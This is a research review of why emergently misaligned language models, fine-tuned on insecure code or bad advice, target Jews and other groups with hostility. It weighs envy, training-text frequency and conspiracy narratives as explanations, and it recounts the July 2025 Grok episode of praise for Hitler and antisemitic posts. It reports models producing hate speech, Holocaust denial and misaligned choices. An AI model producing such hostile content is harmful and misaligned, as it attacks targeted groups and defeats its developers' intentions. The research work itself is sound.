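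Assistant training may therefore make a model describe groups as warmer than its pretraining text does. If fine-tuning on insecure code undid some of that change, the model would again describe competent groups as colder, which could lead to envious prejudice. This is speculative, because the researchers compared different models instead of one model before and after training. The scores are also averages over all 87 groups, so they don't show whether descriptions of Jews would change more than those of other groups.

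Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, also found that chatbots rate groups more positively than people do but keep much of the same ranking. They had 97 people and three models rate the warmth and competence of seven groups, including gay men, lesbians, bisexual people and nonbinary people. The human averages ranged from about 2 to 4 out of 5, while the models' averages stayed between 3 and 4. The models' rankings correlated strongly with the human ones for competence and moderately for warmth, though seven groups are too few for a precise comparison. Gemini 1.5's ratings differed most from the human pattern.

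The four minority groups scored low on competence, and bisexual and nonbinary people also scored low on warmth. LGBTQ people were among the most frequent targets of both PaLM 2 and Mistral in the escalation audit. If these ratings are a fair guide, envy is a poor explanation for those attacks. Contempt is a better one, at least for bisexual and nonbinary people.

Ostrow and Lopez had the models write stories, which were often about hardship. In one, a whole village condemned a bisexual character. Such a story may invite sympathy for the character, but it also repeats the association between bisexual people and social rejection. Counting such associations cannot show whether a model's answers would favor the character or the village.

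### From stereotypes to hostile treatment

The envy explanation needs evidence that a group's place on the map affects how a model treats it. *Artificial Impressions* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) comes closest, although it studies the people who write to a model instead of the groups the model writes about. Deas and McKeown had three small open models generate messages from imaginary users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". They then trained probes to detect from a model's internal activity whether the user behind a message was warm or cold, and competent or incompetent.

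The probes for warmth were right 80–90% of the time, and those for competence 75–85%. When the models were asked for their impression of the user, their accuracy was close to chance because they nearly always gave a flattering answer. Asking a model about its stereotypes can therefore miss information that it has encoded.

Deas and McKeown next applied the probes to 2,000 real conversations. A larger model rated all three models' answers higher when the probes indicated a warmer or more competent user. The three models also hedged more when the user seemed incompetent. These are correlations, and clear, polite questions may be easier to answer well. But the pattern resembles the neglect that the BIAS map predicts for groups seen as incompetent, rather than an attack.

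Deas and McKeown also found some evidence about Black Americans by comparing matching texts in African American Language and in the English typical of white Americans. The probes rated the writers of the African American Language versions as clearly less competent and slightly less warm. These ratings are closer to contemptuous prejudice than the middling ones Black people received in the 2002 survey. They also fit the research on dialect and punishment that Science News covered. But the dialect may call to mind poor Black people in particular, so the result may not apply to Black people in general.

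None of these studies tested a misaligned model. No published study seems to have measured warmth and competence for a set of groups and then checked whether those scores predict hostility after fine-tuning. Such a study would have to compare models before and after fine-tuning. The benchmark by Domingues and colleagues does this, but it does not compare them group by group.

Fine-tuning may also change how a model rates groups on warmth and competence. The studies of ordinary models mostly capture stereotypes that are common in society, whereas a Nazi character would rate Jews far lower on warmth than most people do. If fine-tuning on bad code brings out such a character, ratings measured beforehand could predict the wrong targets. A researcher would have to measure warmth and competence again in the misaligned model, then check whether those ratings lead to its hostility or the change in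 character produces both.

The existing maps of models' warmth and competence stereotypes fit the results of the escalation audit poorly. Llama 3.3 treats CEOs and lawyers as competent but cold, yet neither they nor rich people were among the most frequent targets of PaLM 2 or Mistral.

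## How often groups appear in training text

The simplest alternative to the envy explanation is that models attack the groups that people attack in the training text. KhudaBukhsh holds roughly this view. *AI chatbots are creating more hateful online content* (Guarino, 2025) quotes him as saying that models "are learning all these things from the data". He also pointed out that a model can combine things it learned separately. If some writers say that exterminating pests is fine and others compare a group to cockroaches, a model may write that killing the group's members is fine, even if nobody wrote exactly that.

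The envy and frequency explanations both assume that models learn prejudice from text. If the frequency explanation is right, only the number of attacks matters, so models should be equally hostile to any two groups that writers attack equally often in the training text, whether the writers envied or despised them.

### Three kinds of frequency

"Equally often" could refer to total mentions (how often a group appears in the text), hostile mentions (how often it appears in hostile passages) or hostile share (the percentage of its mentions that are hostile).

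| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Total mentions | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Hostile mentions | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Hostile share | 2% | 10% |

If total mentions matter, the model should attack group A more often. If hostile mentions matter, it should attack both groups equally often. If the share of mentions that are hostile matters, it should attack group B five times as often.

A language model predicts what is likely to come next, so which count matters probably depends on the test. When a researcher names a group, the model's answer should depend on the hostile share, meaning how often hostile words accompany that name. When a hostile model generates its own target, the number of hostile mentions should matter, because the model should produce the names that appear most in hostile text. Hostile share is therefore the natural predictor for AE Studio's experiment, and hostile mentions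 for the escalation audit. Total mentions have no direct connection with hostility.

The unmodified GPT-4o gave only positive answers about every group, so the explanation also assumes that fine-tuning brings back hostility that safety training had suppressed. If the fine-tuned model is more hostile than its training text, the ratio between the groups' rates of hostile answers should shrink. For example, if the odds of a hostile answer were ten times as high as in the text for both groups, the rates would be about 17% for group A and 53% for group B, a ratio of about three, compared with five in the text. On this assumption, a fivefold gap in a misaligned model's answers would require an even larger gap in the hostile share of its training text.

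### Counting mentions

OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's training text, so researchers can count mentions of groups only in other collections of text. Meta published some figures for its own model's training text in *Llama 2* (2023). The table combines two of these figures: the share of documents that mention any term in a category, such as religion, and the share of those documents that use a particular term.

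| Term | Share of all documents |
|---|---|
| Christian | 2.6% |
| Chinese | 2.4% |
| African | 2.2% |
| Asian | 1.4% |
| Jewish | 1.0% |
| gay | 1.0% |
| Mexican | 0.7% |

In Meta's count, "Jewish" was one of the five most common religion terms and "Muslim" was not, so "Muslim" appeared in fewer documents. Meta left out "black" and "white" because people often use those words for things other than race, so the count doesn't show whether Jews or Black people are mentioned more often.

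Total mentions of a group are a poor predictor of how hostile a model will be to it. "Christian" is more than twice as common as "Jewish", but AE Studio's model was much more hostile to Jews than to Christians. Llama 2 doesn't fit well either, since Dutta and colleagues singled it out for bias against Muslims.

Many mentions also have nothing to do with prejudice. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which describes a newer collection of web text, reports that "dating" was strongly associated with the names of most religious groups, especially "Jewish". Text from dating sites adds to a group's total mentions without teaching a model anything hostile about it.

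### Counting hostile mentions

Hostile mentions are harder to count because software must classify the writer's attitude toward the group. Most studies of training text instead count negative or emotional words near a group's name.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a cleaned-up collection of web pages, and counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mention "Jewish" or "Arab". Of the 3.4 million such words near "Jewish", 73.2% were positive, compared with 65.7% of the 1.2 million near "Arab". That leaves about 910,000 negative words near "Jewish" and 410,000 near "Arab", so "Jewish" appeared near more negative words in total, even though a smaller share of the words near it were negative.

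The researchers made these counts to look for the source of a bias they had already found in a question-answering model originally trained on C4. Each question in their test described people from two ethnic groups and asked, for example, which one was a bad driver. Across 294,000 questions about 15 groups, "Jewish" was among the groups the model treated most favorably, and "Arab" was among those it treated least favorably. This matches each group's share of negative words, although the researchers say they did not show that the text caused the bias. AE Studio's model was more hostile to Jews than to Arabs, which matches the number of negative words instead, even though the share should matter more when a researcher names the group.

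*Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?* (2023) allows a comparison between Jews and Black people. The researchers searched for sentences containing both a term for a group and a word for anger, fear, joy or sadness. The table gives the percentage of these matches that involved anger.

| Text | Jewish | Muslim | Christian | African American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (sample) | 13.5% | 11.2% | 6.2% | 7.7% |
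| Wikipedia | 13.9% | 11.7% | 8.6% | 10.7% |
| BookCorpus | 18.6% | 13.7% | 12.2% | 17.1% |
| WebText (sample) | 19.6% | 15.1% | 12.9% | 16.5% |

Jewish terms come first in all four collections, as the frequency explanation requires. But the Jewish figure is only 1.1 to 1.8 times the African American figure, far below five times. Anger near a group's name is also not necessarily hostility toward the group. A report of Jews protesting angrily after an attack on a synagogue would count the same as an antisemitic rant.

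The type of emotion also varied. In every collection, fear was more common near Muslim terms than near terms for the other two religious groups. This difference fits the stereotype of Muslims as dangerous, but a single count of negative words would not show it.

The choice of words and method can change which group gets the lowest sentiment score. *The Pile* (2021) scored the words that typically appear near group names in an open collection of the same name. "Jew" had the lowest score of six religious terms, and "black", in phrases such as "black man", had the lowest of the racial terms. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) studied ten collections, including the Pile, and measured sentiment in nine of them. It scored whole sentences and used the names of religions. Sentences with "black" were more negative in all nine, while those with most other terms were neutral or slightly positive.

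By that measure, a model should be more hostile to Black people than to Jews, but AE Studio found the opposite. Negative sentences about a group are not necessarily racist. For example, one of the words most typical of "black" in the Pile was "unarmed", probably from news reports about police shootings, which are negative but often written with sympathy for the victim.

### How filtering changes the counts

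Counts from the raw web may also differ from counts in the training text, because developers often filter the web text first. The creators of C4 deleted every page that contained a word from a list of mostly sexual and offensive terms. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, this removed 42% of documents in African American English but 6.2% of those in the English typical of white Americans. If the deleted pages contained many friendly mentions of Black people, the filter could have raised the hostile share of the mentions that remained.

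Filters also miss a lot of hate speech. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) found hate speech in Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, even after filtering. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters on sentences from the same archive. The filters often missed explicit hate speech but flagged harmless mentions of some groups. Of the sentences flagged by at least one filter, a list of sexual terms caught 76.8% of those about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people. Human readers would have kept 88.5% of the flagged text they checked. Stranisci and colleagues studied gender and region of origin, so their results don't show how filters affect text about Jews or Black Americans.

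### Social Bias Frames as a rough check

Social Bias Frames, the collection of stereotypes that Dutta and colleagues used in their audit, provides a rough count of hostile mentions. They took 25,467 stereotypes about the 18 groups targeted most often in the collection, and they report that it has 8,256 entries about Black people. If their sample included all of those entries, 32% of it was about Black people.

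Dutta and colleagues don't give a figure for Jews. Entries about Jews would have to make up almost half of the remaining 17,211 to outnumber those about Black people, with 16 other groups sharing the rest. So if this collection resembled training text, hostile mentions alone would probably put Black people first.

However, the collection is a poor stand-in for GPT-4o's training text. Researchers compiled it to study offensive language in social media posts, so it contains few of the neutral mentions needed to calculate what share of each group's mentions are hostile. It also omits the books, news archives and long conspiracy tracts that a model may learn from. Many entries are nearly identical, such as "Black people are criminals" and "All black people are criminals", so the totals partly reflect how often people repeat the same stereotype. The collection weakens the claim that Jews are the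 group people attack most online, but it can't show which groups the training text attacked most.

### Do exploits and hatred appear in the same places?

The frequency explanation also has to account for why training on insecure code would make a model hostile to anyone. One conjecture is that hateful talk and code for breaking into computers often appear on the same forums, so a model that learned from those forums would associate the two. Fine-tuning it on insecure code would then make it more likely to produce all kinds of text like that found on the forums, including abuse. It would target the groups that these forums attack, even if other groups are attacked more on the web as a whole.

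Ben Hoffman, quoted in thezvi's *On Emergent Misalignment*, suggested a different link. He thinks most bad code and bad behavior in training text may come from people who want to "mess things up on purpose". People also use the same words of approval and disapproval for code and for conduct, so a model may learn one general idea of badness. This account doesn't require exploits and hatred to appear on the same website, but it doesn't explain why a model would attack one group more than another.

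Betley and colleagues' results fit Hoffman's account better, because the broad misalignment disappeared when users asked for the same insecure code for teaching. If the code itself evoked hateful forums, it should have done so in both cases. A defender of the forum explanation could reply that a teaching request evokes textbooks instead. But Betley and colleagues also saw some misalignment after training on numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and Wang and colleagues saw it after training on bad advice, and neither kind of data suggests hacking forums.

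There is some evidence of a link in the other direction. *SoK* (2025) fine-tuned two models on online comments and asked them to write code. Both models produced more security flaws, and toxic comments increased the number of flaws more than harmless ones did. The code still worked as well as before, so the models had not simply become worse at programming. But either shared forums or a general idea of badness could explain this result.

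Tracing the behavior to particular documents would be more direct. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) identified internal features that changed when four open models became misaligned. It then retrieved documents linked to those features and fine-tuned models on them to test whether the documents caused misalignment on their own. To support the shared-forum idea, such documents would have to include pages that mix exploits with abuse of particular groups.

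In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar each test question was to the fine-tuning data. The more similar a question was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. If shared forums explain AE Studio's result, questions about Jews should be closer to insecure code by this measure than questions about Black people.

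### An experiment that changed the pretraining text

To show that text causes a model's behavior, researchers have to do more than count words. They have to change the text and train a new model, which is expensive. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this for text about AI in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and varied only the AI-related text. They then gave each model scenarios in which an AI must choose between a safe action and a misaligned one.

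For two of the models, about 1% of the training text consisted of invented documents about AI behaving well or badly. The documents covered situations like those in some of the test questions but not others.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
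| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

These results show that training text about a subject can change a model's behavior. They also suggest that the share of that text that is hostile may matter more than the amount. Adding good examples worked much better than removing most AI-related text, even though all the bad examples remained. If the same is true of social groups, friendly text about a group could protect it even when the amount of hostile text stays the same.

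Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same assistant and safety training and fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice. Every model became emergently misaligned, and none of the four kinds of pretraining text consistently protected against this. Even the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI gave extreme answers. Changing the pretraining text can therefore greatly affect a model's ordinary behavior without preventing emergent misalignment.

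Text about social groups could still influence which groups a misaligned model attacks, even if pretraining text has little effect on whether the model becomes misaligned. Tice and colleagues did not deliberately change text about social groups or measure hostility by group, and none of their fine-tuning data was insecure code. In one example consistent with such an influence, the model trained without most AI-related text said that men should hold most decision-making power after it was fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Removing text about AI would have left most of the sexist text in its training data.

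## Conspiracy stories and the Grok incident of July 2025

A conspiracy narrative may affect a model's choice of target more than other hostile text does, so a count that weights all hostile passages equally may understate its influence. Such a story can begin with almost any misfortune and end with the same hidden culprit, so a model could start from many different subjects and still end up attacking one group. On this account, misaligned models often attack Jews because Jews are usually the group blamed in the conspiracy stories the models learned from.

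### The culprit's role

Researchers who build software to detect conspiracy theories look for shared roles as well as shared subjects. *UCSC NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 10* (2026) describes roles such as the actor, the victim and the evidence. *Conspiracy Frame* (2026) defines a conspiracy theory as a story in which an evil group carries out a secret plan to hurt its victims, and catastrophe will follow unless someone stops it. The victims might be Christians, and the evil group might be "elites" or the media. *Classifying Conspiratorial Narratives At Scale* (2024) lists similar elements: events, actors, a goal, actions, consequences and a target. According to *Which side are you on?* (2022), these stories also propose ways for the victims to fight back, which may be why they lead so easily to calls for violence.

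The same name can fill different roles in conspiracy stories. In the online discussions that *Which side are you on?* analysed, Bill Gates and vaccines could each be the threat or the threatened, depending on the context. A model therefore has to learn who the culprit usually is as well as the plot.

When a text describes a disaster and hints that someone planned it, a language model is likely to continue by naming a group that conspiracy stories often blame. This could make one group the most frequent target overall even if it is not the main target on any single subject. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hostile model writes equally often about ten subjects. On each subject, half of its attacks are on a group linked only to that subject, such as immigrants when the subject is jobs. Another 20% are conspiracy stories, and half of those blame Jews. Jews then receive 10% of all attacks,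 while each of the ten other groups receives 5%.

People blame Jews for very different misfortunes. Halevy (2023), in *A Group-Specific Approach to NLP for Hate Speech Detection*, reviews research on Greeks who blamed Jews for the financial crisis and a Hungarian website that blamed them for communism. Another study in the review found that antisemitic content rose sevenfold on French social media channels and thirteenfold on German ones between early 2020 and 2021, largely because people blamed Jews for Covid-19. *Monitoring the evolution of antisemitic discourse on extremist social media using BERT* (2024) found posts about Jewish control of the economy, culture and politics. Some mentioned "Zionist reptilians", a phrase that combines antisemitism with a theory that alien reptiles rule the world disguised as politicians.

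Conspiracy stories about weaker groups can also end up blaming Jews. Dyrendal (2019), in *Conspiracy Beliefs about Jews and Muslims in Norway*, notes that elaborate theories about immigration or Roma crime often place a more powerful enemy, such as Jews, behind the weaker group. KhudaBukhsh described models that similarly moved from other groups to Jews.

None of this shows that conspiracy stories cast Jews as the culprits more often than any other group. LSE's *Book Review* (2015) describes a study by the political scientists Uscinski and Parent, who studied more than 100,000 letters to American newspapers, partly to learn which groups people accuse of conspiring. But no published count seems to compare how often different groups are cast as the culprits in the kind of text that models learn from. Jews are plausibly cast this way most often in Western text, but this is an assumption.

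### Who dislikes powerful groups

Some people are more inclined than others to believe conspiracy theories of any kind. Psychologists call this tendency conspiracy mentality. *Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures* (Bruder, Haffke and colleagues, 2013) presents a short questionnaire to measure it.

Imhoff and Bruder (2014), in *Speaking (un-)truth to power*, compared conspiracy mentality with two other political attitudes across three studies with 854 participants. People with a stronger conspiracy mentality were more prejudiced against powerful groups, which participants found less likeable and more threatening than weak ones. Right-wing authoritarianism, which involves submission to authority and convention, and social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups ranking above others, showed the opposite pattern. Nera, Wagner-Egger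 and colleagues (2021), in *A Power-Challenging Theory of Society, or a Conservative Mindset?*, give bankers, Americans and Jews as examples of powerful groups, and Muslims and Roma as examples of weak ones.

If people with these attitudes also write differently, a model's targets could depend on which kind of writer it resembles. A model that writes like a conspiracy theorist should attack Jews more than Black people, as AE Studio's did, while one that writes like an ordinary authoritarian should attack Black people more. A Nazi character would presumably have both attitudes, so the toxic persona feature that OpenAI's researchers found doesn't show which attitude matters more.

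### The conspiracy stereotype of Jews

The Polish psychologists Mirosław Kofta and Grzegorz Sędek identified three parts of what they call a conspiracy stereotype. People who hold it believe that a group works together to dominate others, uses deception to do so and cares only about itself. Dyrendal explains that people with this stereotype see individual members as carrying out the will of the whole group.

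Kofta and Bilewicz (2011) report in *The Demons of Anti-Semitism* that Poles saw Jews, Germans, Americans and Russians as all seeking power, but thought Jews were unusually secretive about it. In their 2009 survey, 64% of Poles said Jews operate behind the scenes, and 44% agreed that Jews seek world domination. Left-wing and right-wing respondents had similar levels of antisemitism. Belief in a Jewish conspiracy was more closely linked to support for discrimination than religious antisemitism was.

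The conspiracy stereotype seems to matter most when politics is unsettled. In one study that Kofta and Bilewicz describe, researchers measured the stereotype among vocational students and four weeks later asked about their attitudes toward Jews. Half of the students took part in the month of a parliamentary election and half in the second month after it. The stereotype strongly predicted prejudice before the election but much less afterwards, except for the acceptance of discrimination.

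*What breeds conspiracy antisemitism?* (Kofta, Soral and Bilewicz, 2020) reports four studies of why people believe in a Jewish conspiracy. In a survey of 812 people, those who felt they had no control over politics were more likely to believe in one, while those who felt uncertain about politics were not. A study that followed 476 people over time gave the same result. In an experiment with 172 participants, making people feel politically powerless increased their belief in German and Russian conspiracies as well as a Jewish one. A crisis may therefore make people suspect any group they already distrust, and which group they choose depends on the stories they know.

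The link between conspiracy stories and Jews may also work in both directions. PsyPost's *Neutral information about Jews triggers conspiracy thinking in Trump voters, study finds* describes an American experiment by Jacob Lewis. Conspiracy content made Joe Biden's supporters think Jews had more political and economic power. Among Donald Trump's supporters, neutral information about Jewish history increased belief in conspiracy theories. If a model has learned a similar association, naming Jews in a neutral question could make it more likely to produce a conspiracy story. The explanation would then also cover AE Studio's experiment, where researchers named a group in every question.

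But people can believe in a Jewish conspiracy without being drawn to conspiracy theories in general. In a Malaysian survey, *Social Psychological Origins of Conspiracy Theories* found that this belief correlated only weakly (0.17) with general conspiracy belief, and more strongly (about 0.5 in size) with racism and hostility to Israel. For these respondents, the theory may have mainly expressed a prejudice they already had.

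### When people can choose their own culprit

A German experiment came close to testing whom people have in mind when they hear about unnamed conspirators. Endtricht and Kanol (2024), in *Conspiracy beliefs and negative attitudes towards outgroups in times of crises*, randomly divided a representative sample into four groups. Three groups read that, according to some people, unnamed groups were deliberately spreading diseases, causing economic crises or starting wars. The fourth read nothing. Everyone then rated six national, religious or migrant groups from 0 to 10. The table shows how much each text increased dislike, based on 1,972 people. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

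| Group rated | Disease | Economic crisis | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese people | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Muslims | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Russians | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Americans | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Jews | 0.45 | 0.21* | 0.36 |
| Refugees | 0.29* | 0.30* | 0.28* |

Ratings of Jews did not worsen the most for any of the three crises, which is evidence against the idea that Jews are the default culprits. The economic result is especially hard to reconcile with that idea, because both conspiracy narratives and Glick's account of scapegoating predict that people will blame Jews for economic disasters. But the differences between groups are small, and the margins of error overlap. Germans may also be reluctant to admit hostility to Jews in a survey. Among those who read about economic crises, people who believed the suggestion more strongly did have worse opinions of Jews, refugees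 and Americans.

In Norway, too, more people agreed with conspiracy claims about Muslims than with claims about Jews. In a 2017 survey that Dyrendal analysed, 12.9% of respondents strongly agreed that Muslims want to take over Europe, while 3.6% strongly agreed that "World Jewry" works behind the scenes to promote Jewish interests. The two statements aren't equivalent, because the one about Muslims doesn't mention secrecy. But in another survey, 9.5% strongly agreed that Muslims were lying to hide a planned takeover, compared with 4.0% for a statement about Israel controlling American politics.

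These results weaken the idea that a conspiracy story always ends up blaming Jews. They may be weaker evidence about language models, because pretraining text doesn't give each person equal weight as surveys do. A few devoted conspiracy theorists can write far more than thousands of people with milder prejudices, and older books and web pages remain in the text after public opinion has changed.

### Plotting in the models' own words

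PaLM 2's hostile text contains the conspiracy story's typical accusations. In the escalation audit, Dutta and colleagues listed the ten words closest to each of nine group names in that text. The list for "Jews" had three words about plotting, "conspiring", "scheming" and "conniving". No other list had such a word. The words closest to "Muslims" included "fanatical" and "sharia", and those closest to "women" included "cooking", "emotional" and "childrearing".

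"Greedy" was also close to "Jews", which fits both resentment of wealth and a conspiracy story. But envy of success doesn't require secrecy, so the words about plotting fit the conspiracy account better. Closeness depends on the contexts in which words appear, so it doesn't measure how often PaLM 2 accused Jews of plotting.

Dutta and colleagues also examined 10,484 outputs that mentioned the Holocaust. Mistral classified 94.9% of them as misrepresenting it, and the researchers found a similar pattern when they read 200 themselves. Some outputs denied the Holocaust and others blamed Jews for it. Denial is a conspiracy theory because it requires a vast number of people to have coordinated a lie. One output from PaLM 2 claimed that the supposed liars wanted sympathy and power. Another, from Alpaca, blamed a single group, whose name the researchers concealed, for the slave trade, the opioid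 crisis and other social ills. Kofta and Bilewicz consider such a "source of all evil" typical of conspiracy theories.

A wider range of accusations would give a better test. Halevy proposed 14 antisemitic myths and stereotypes to check in language models, based on material from the Anti-Defamation League and other Jewish organisations. They fit the competing explanations to different degrees:

- Several are about hidden power or plots, such as the myths that Jews control the media, economy and weather, are loyal only to Israel, or kill Christian children for rituals. Holocaust denial is also on the list.
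- Stereotypes of Jews as rich, clever and hardworking are closer to envy.
- The association of Jews with dirt suggests contempt.
- Others concern religion, appearance, race or Jewish women, including the myth that Jews killed Jesus and the stereotype of the smothering Jewish mother.

Halevy suggests measuring whether words such as "powerful" and "media" are closer to "Jewish" than to "white" or "Christian" in a model's word embedding, but reports no results for any model. Like the association audit, this test could not distinguish knowledge of antisemitism from hostility toward Jews.

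### What happened to Grok

In July 2025, Grok, a widely used chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, began to praise Hitler in public replies on Musk's social network, X. The incident provides rare evidence of how a deployed system behaves, but nobody controlled what users asked Grok.

On 4 July, Musk claimed that xAI had "significantly improved" Grok, according to KnowTechie's *Grok and xAI apologize for "horrific behavior"*. Over that holiday weekend, xAI also changed the chatbot's published instructions. The new version included an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025).

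On Tuesday 8 July, xAI noticed a problem with Grok. The chatbot had praised Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, according to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts*. It also called itself "MechaHitler". X deleted some of the posts several hours later. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that Grok's account was frozen that evening, although users could still talk to it privately.

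The company apologised on Saturday 12 July. It said an update had mistakenly added outdated instructions, which were active for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Its engineers experimented with the instructions to find the cause, and Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines they blamed. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging.

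According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values to be more engaging and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown, including hate speech earlier in the same thread. Wccftech's *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage echoing extremist posts* reports that xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

xAI removed the outdated code and said it had restructured the whole system. The consequences went beyond antisemitism, because Grok had also insulted politicians abroad. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* says Poland turned to the European Commission over remarks about Polish politicians. In Turkey, Grok had insulted President Erdoğan, his late mother and Atatürk, the founder of the republic. eWeek reports that the authorities there opened a criminal investigation and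 a court restricted access to Grok's content.

### What one incident can show

Instructions can change a deployed model's behaviour within hours, without fine-tuning. Grok voiced hostility its developers didn't intend, partly because it was following instructions to match its users' tone.

None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so Grok must have got those subjects elsewhere. The obvious sources are the posts it was answering and the text it was trained on. xAI emphasised the posts, and some users were probably trying to provoke Grok. If the subjects came from the posts, the incident shows what extremists on X wrote about that week rather than whom the model would attack unprompted. But Grok must have learned enough about Nazism in training to continue such posts fluently. The statement that the cause was independent of the model may correctly identify what triggered the behaviour,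 but it doesn't explain where all the content came from. Czopek concludes that Grok's training probably also played a role.

The surname posts fit a conspiracy stereotype particularly well. They presented unrelated people as members of a single hostile group that readers could recognise by name, and they did not mention wealth or success. "MechaHitler" also fits the idea that misaligned models take on a character, but a user may have suggested the name.

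However, the incident can't show how much more likely Grok was to target Jews than other groups. Journalists reported the most shocking posts, and praise of Hitler was bound to attract attention. Nobody has published a count of Grok's hostile posts by group, or of how many groups users had already attacked in the threads. Without these figures, we can't calculate a targeting rate to compare with AE Studio's.

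### Conspiracy and envy compared

The conspiracy and envy accounts overlap because people must see a group as competent before they will believe it secretly runs the world. Kofta and Bilewicz themselves use Glick's account to explain belief in a Jewish conspiracy. They found support for it in a representative Polish survey from 2002. People whose economic situation had worsened were more likely to believe in the conspiracy, and believers were more likely to favour discrimination.

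The accounts differ over groups that people accuse of plotting but don't envy. Nera and colleagues distinguish "upward" conspiracy theories, about powerful groups such as banks and governments, from "downward" ones, about groups with little power, such as Muslims, migrants and LGBT people. In the first of their three Belgian studies, with 786 participants, right-wing people were much more likely to believe downward theories, while belief in upward theories was highest at the political extremes. Similarly, *Finding Someone to Blame* compared prejudice against Chinese, Italian and Roma people and found that general Covid conspiracy beliefs independently predicted prejudice only against Roma, a group few people envy.

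Nera and colleagues note that Jews could feature in either kind of theory, because they face discrimination but have also been economically successful in many countries. This might help explain why models target them so often. Someone who hates bankers and someone who hates minorities could both blame Jews, and a model would learn from what both write.

The table compares the accounts with the model results described earlier. The column on plotting is a rough judgement, since no study has ranked all these groups by how often people accuse them of it. The last column shows whether a group was among the most frequent targets of PaLM 2 and Mistral in the escalation audit.

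| Group | Envied in the 2002 surveys | Accused of plotting | AE Studio's result | Frequent target in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jews | yes | often | most extreme hostility | both models |
| Asian people | yes | sometimes | none published | both models |
| Rich people | yes | often | none published | neither model |
| Muslims | no | often | 7% | both models |
| LGBTQ people | no | often | none published | both models |
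| Black people | no | sometimes | under 5% | both models |

Conspiracy narratives explain the results for Muslims better than envy does. Theories about a Muslim takeover of Europe could explain why AE Studio's model was more hostile to Muslims than to Black people, although stereotypes of terrorism could too. Downward conspiracy theories also cover several of the groups PaLM 2 chose, including immigrants, feminists and LGBTQ people.

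Both accounts imply that models would often attack rich people, since people envy them and accuse them of plotting, but neither model did. The audit's wording may be one reason. Another may be that stories about bankers and "globalists" often turn into stories about Jews. Both accounts also fail to explain why women and Black people were among the most frequent targets, or why Mistral attacked people with schizophrenia or dyslexia.

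Asian people would provide a clearer comparison. If envy drives the hostility, a misaligned model should often target them too. If conspiracy stories drive it, the model should target them much less often than Jews, except on subjects such as Covid-19, where there are conspiracy stories about China.

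## How test design can create or hide differences between groups

Part of the measured gap between groups could come from the tests, and envy, conspiracy stories and how often a group appears in training text can't explain that part. Researchers choose which groups to include, what to call them, how to ask the questions, what counts as hostile and who judges the answers. Any of these choices can create a gap between two groups that the model treats alike, or hide a real one.

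### Which groups researchers test

A test can compare only the groups it includes. AE Studio found more extreme hostility toward Jews than toward any other group it tested, but its published results don't cover rich people, homeless people or people with mental illness. HateCheck, a published set of test sentences for hate speech classifiers, covers seven groups, including women, Muslims and Black people but not Jews. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) compared 41 genders, sexual orientations, religions and nationalities but no racial groups, so readers can use its results to compare Jews with Muslims but not with Black people.

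The name researchers use for a group could also affect the results. "Jews" can sound harsher than "Jewish people", and a model might respond to that difference in tone. Khorramrouz and Levy asked safety-trained models for harmful text using both terms and found no significant difference in how often the models refused. However, they did not measure how hostile a misaligned model is.

### How they ask

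The same model can look fair or biased depending on the task. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), Kumar, Gupta and colleagues gave seven models about 45,000 prompts in seven formats. Some prompts openly asked the model to choose between two groups, for instance to lead a team. Others asked it to fill in a blank or finish a sentence. The stereotype score is the share of answered prompts in which the model made the stereotypical choice, so 0.5 means no overall preference.

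GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9% of the open decisions but made the stereotypical choice in all the others, a score of 1.00. It refused only 1.6% of the sentence completions, where it scored 0.574. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to choose the more plausible of two scenarios, it usually chose against the stereotype, scoring 0.156.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that safety-trained models avoid stereotypes when a question is obviously a test of bias but reproduce them when it isn't. Claude's score fits this conclusion, but GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite. The results still establish that a test's format affects how much bias a model shows.

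The test format can change which prejudice looks worse. Averaged over all tasks, the models scored slightly higher for race (0.606) than for religion (0.581), though the difference is well within the margin of error. In sentence completion, however, answers about religion contained stereotypes more often (42%) than answers about race (36%).

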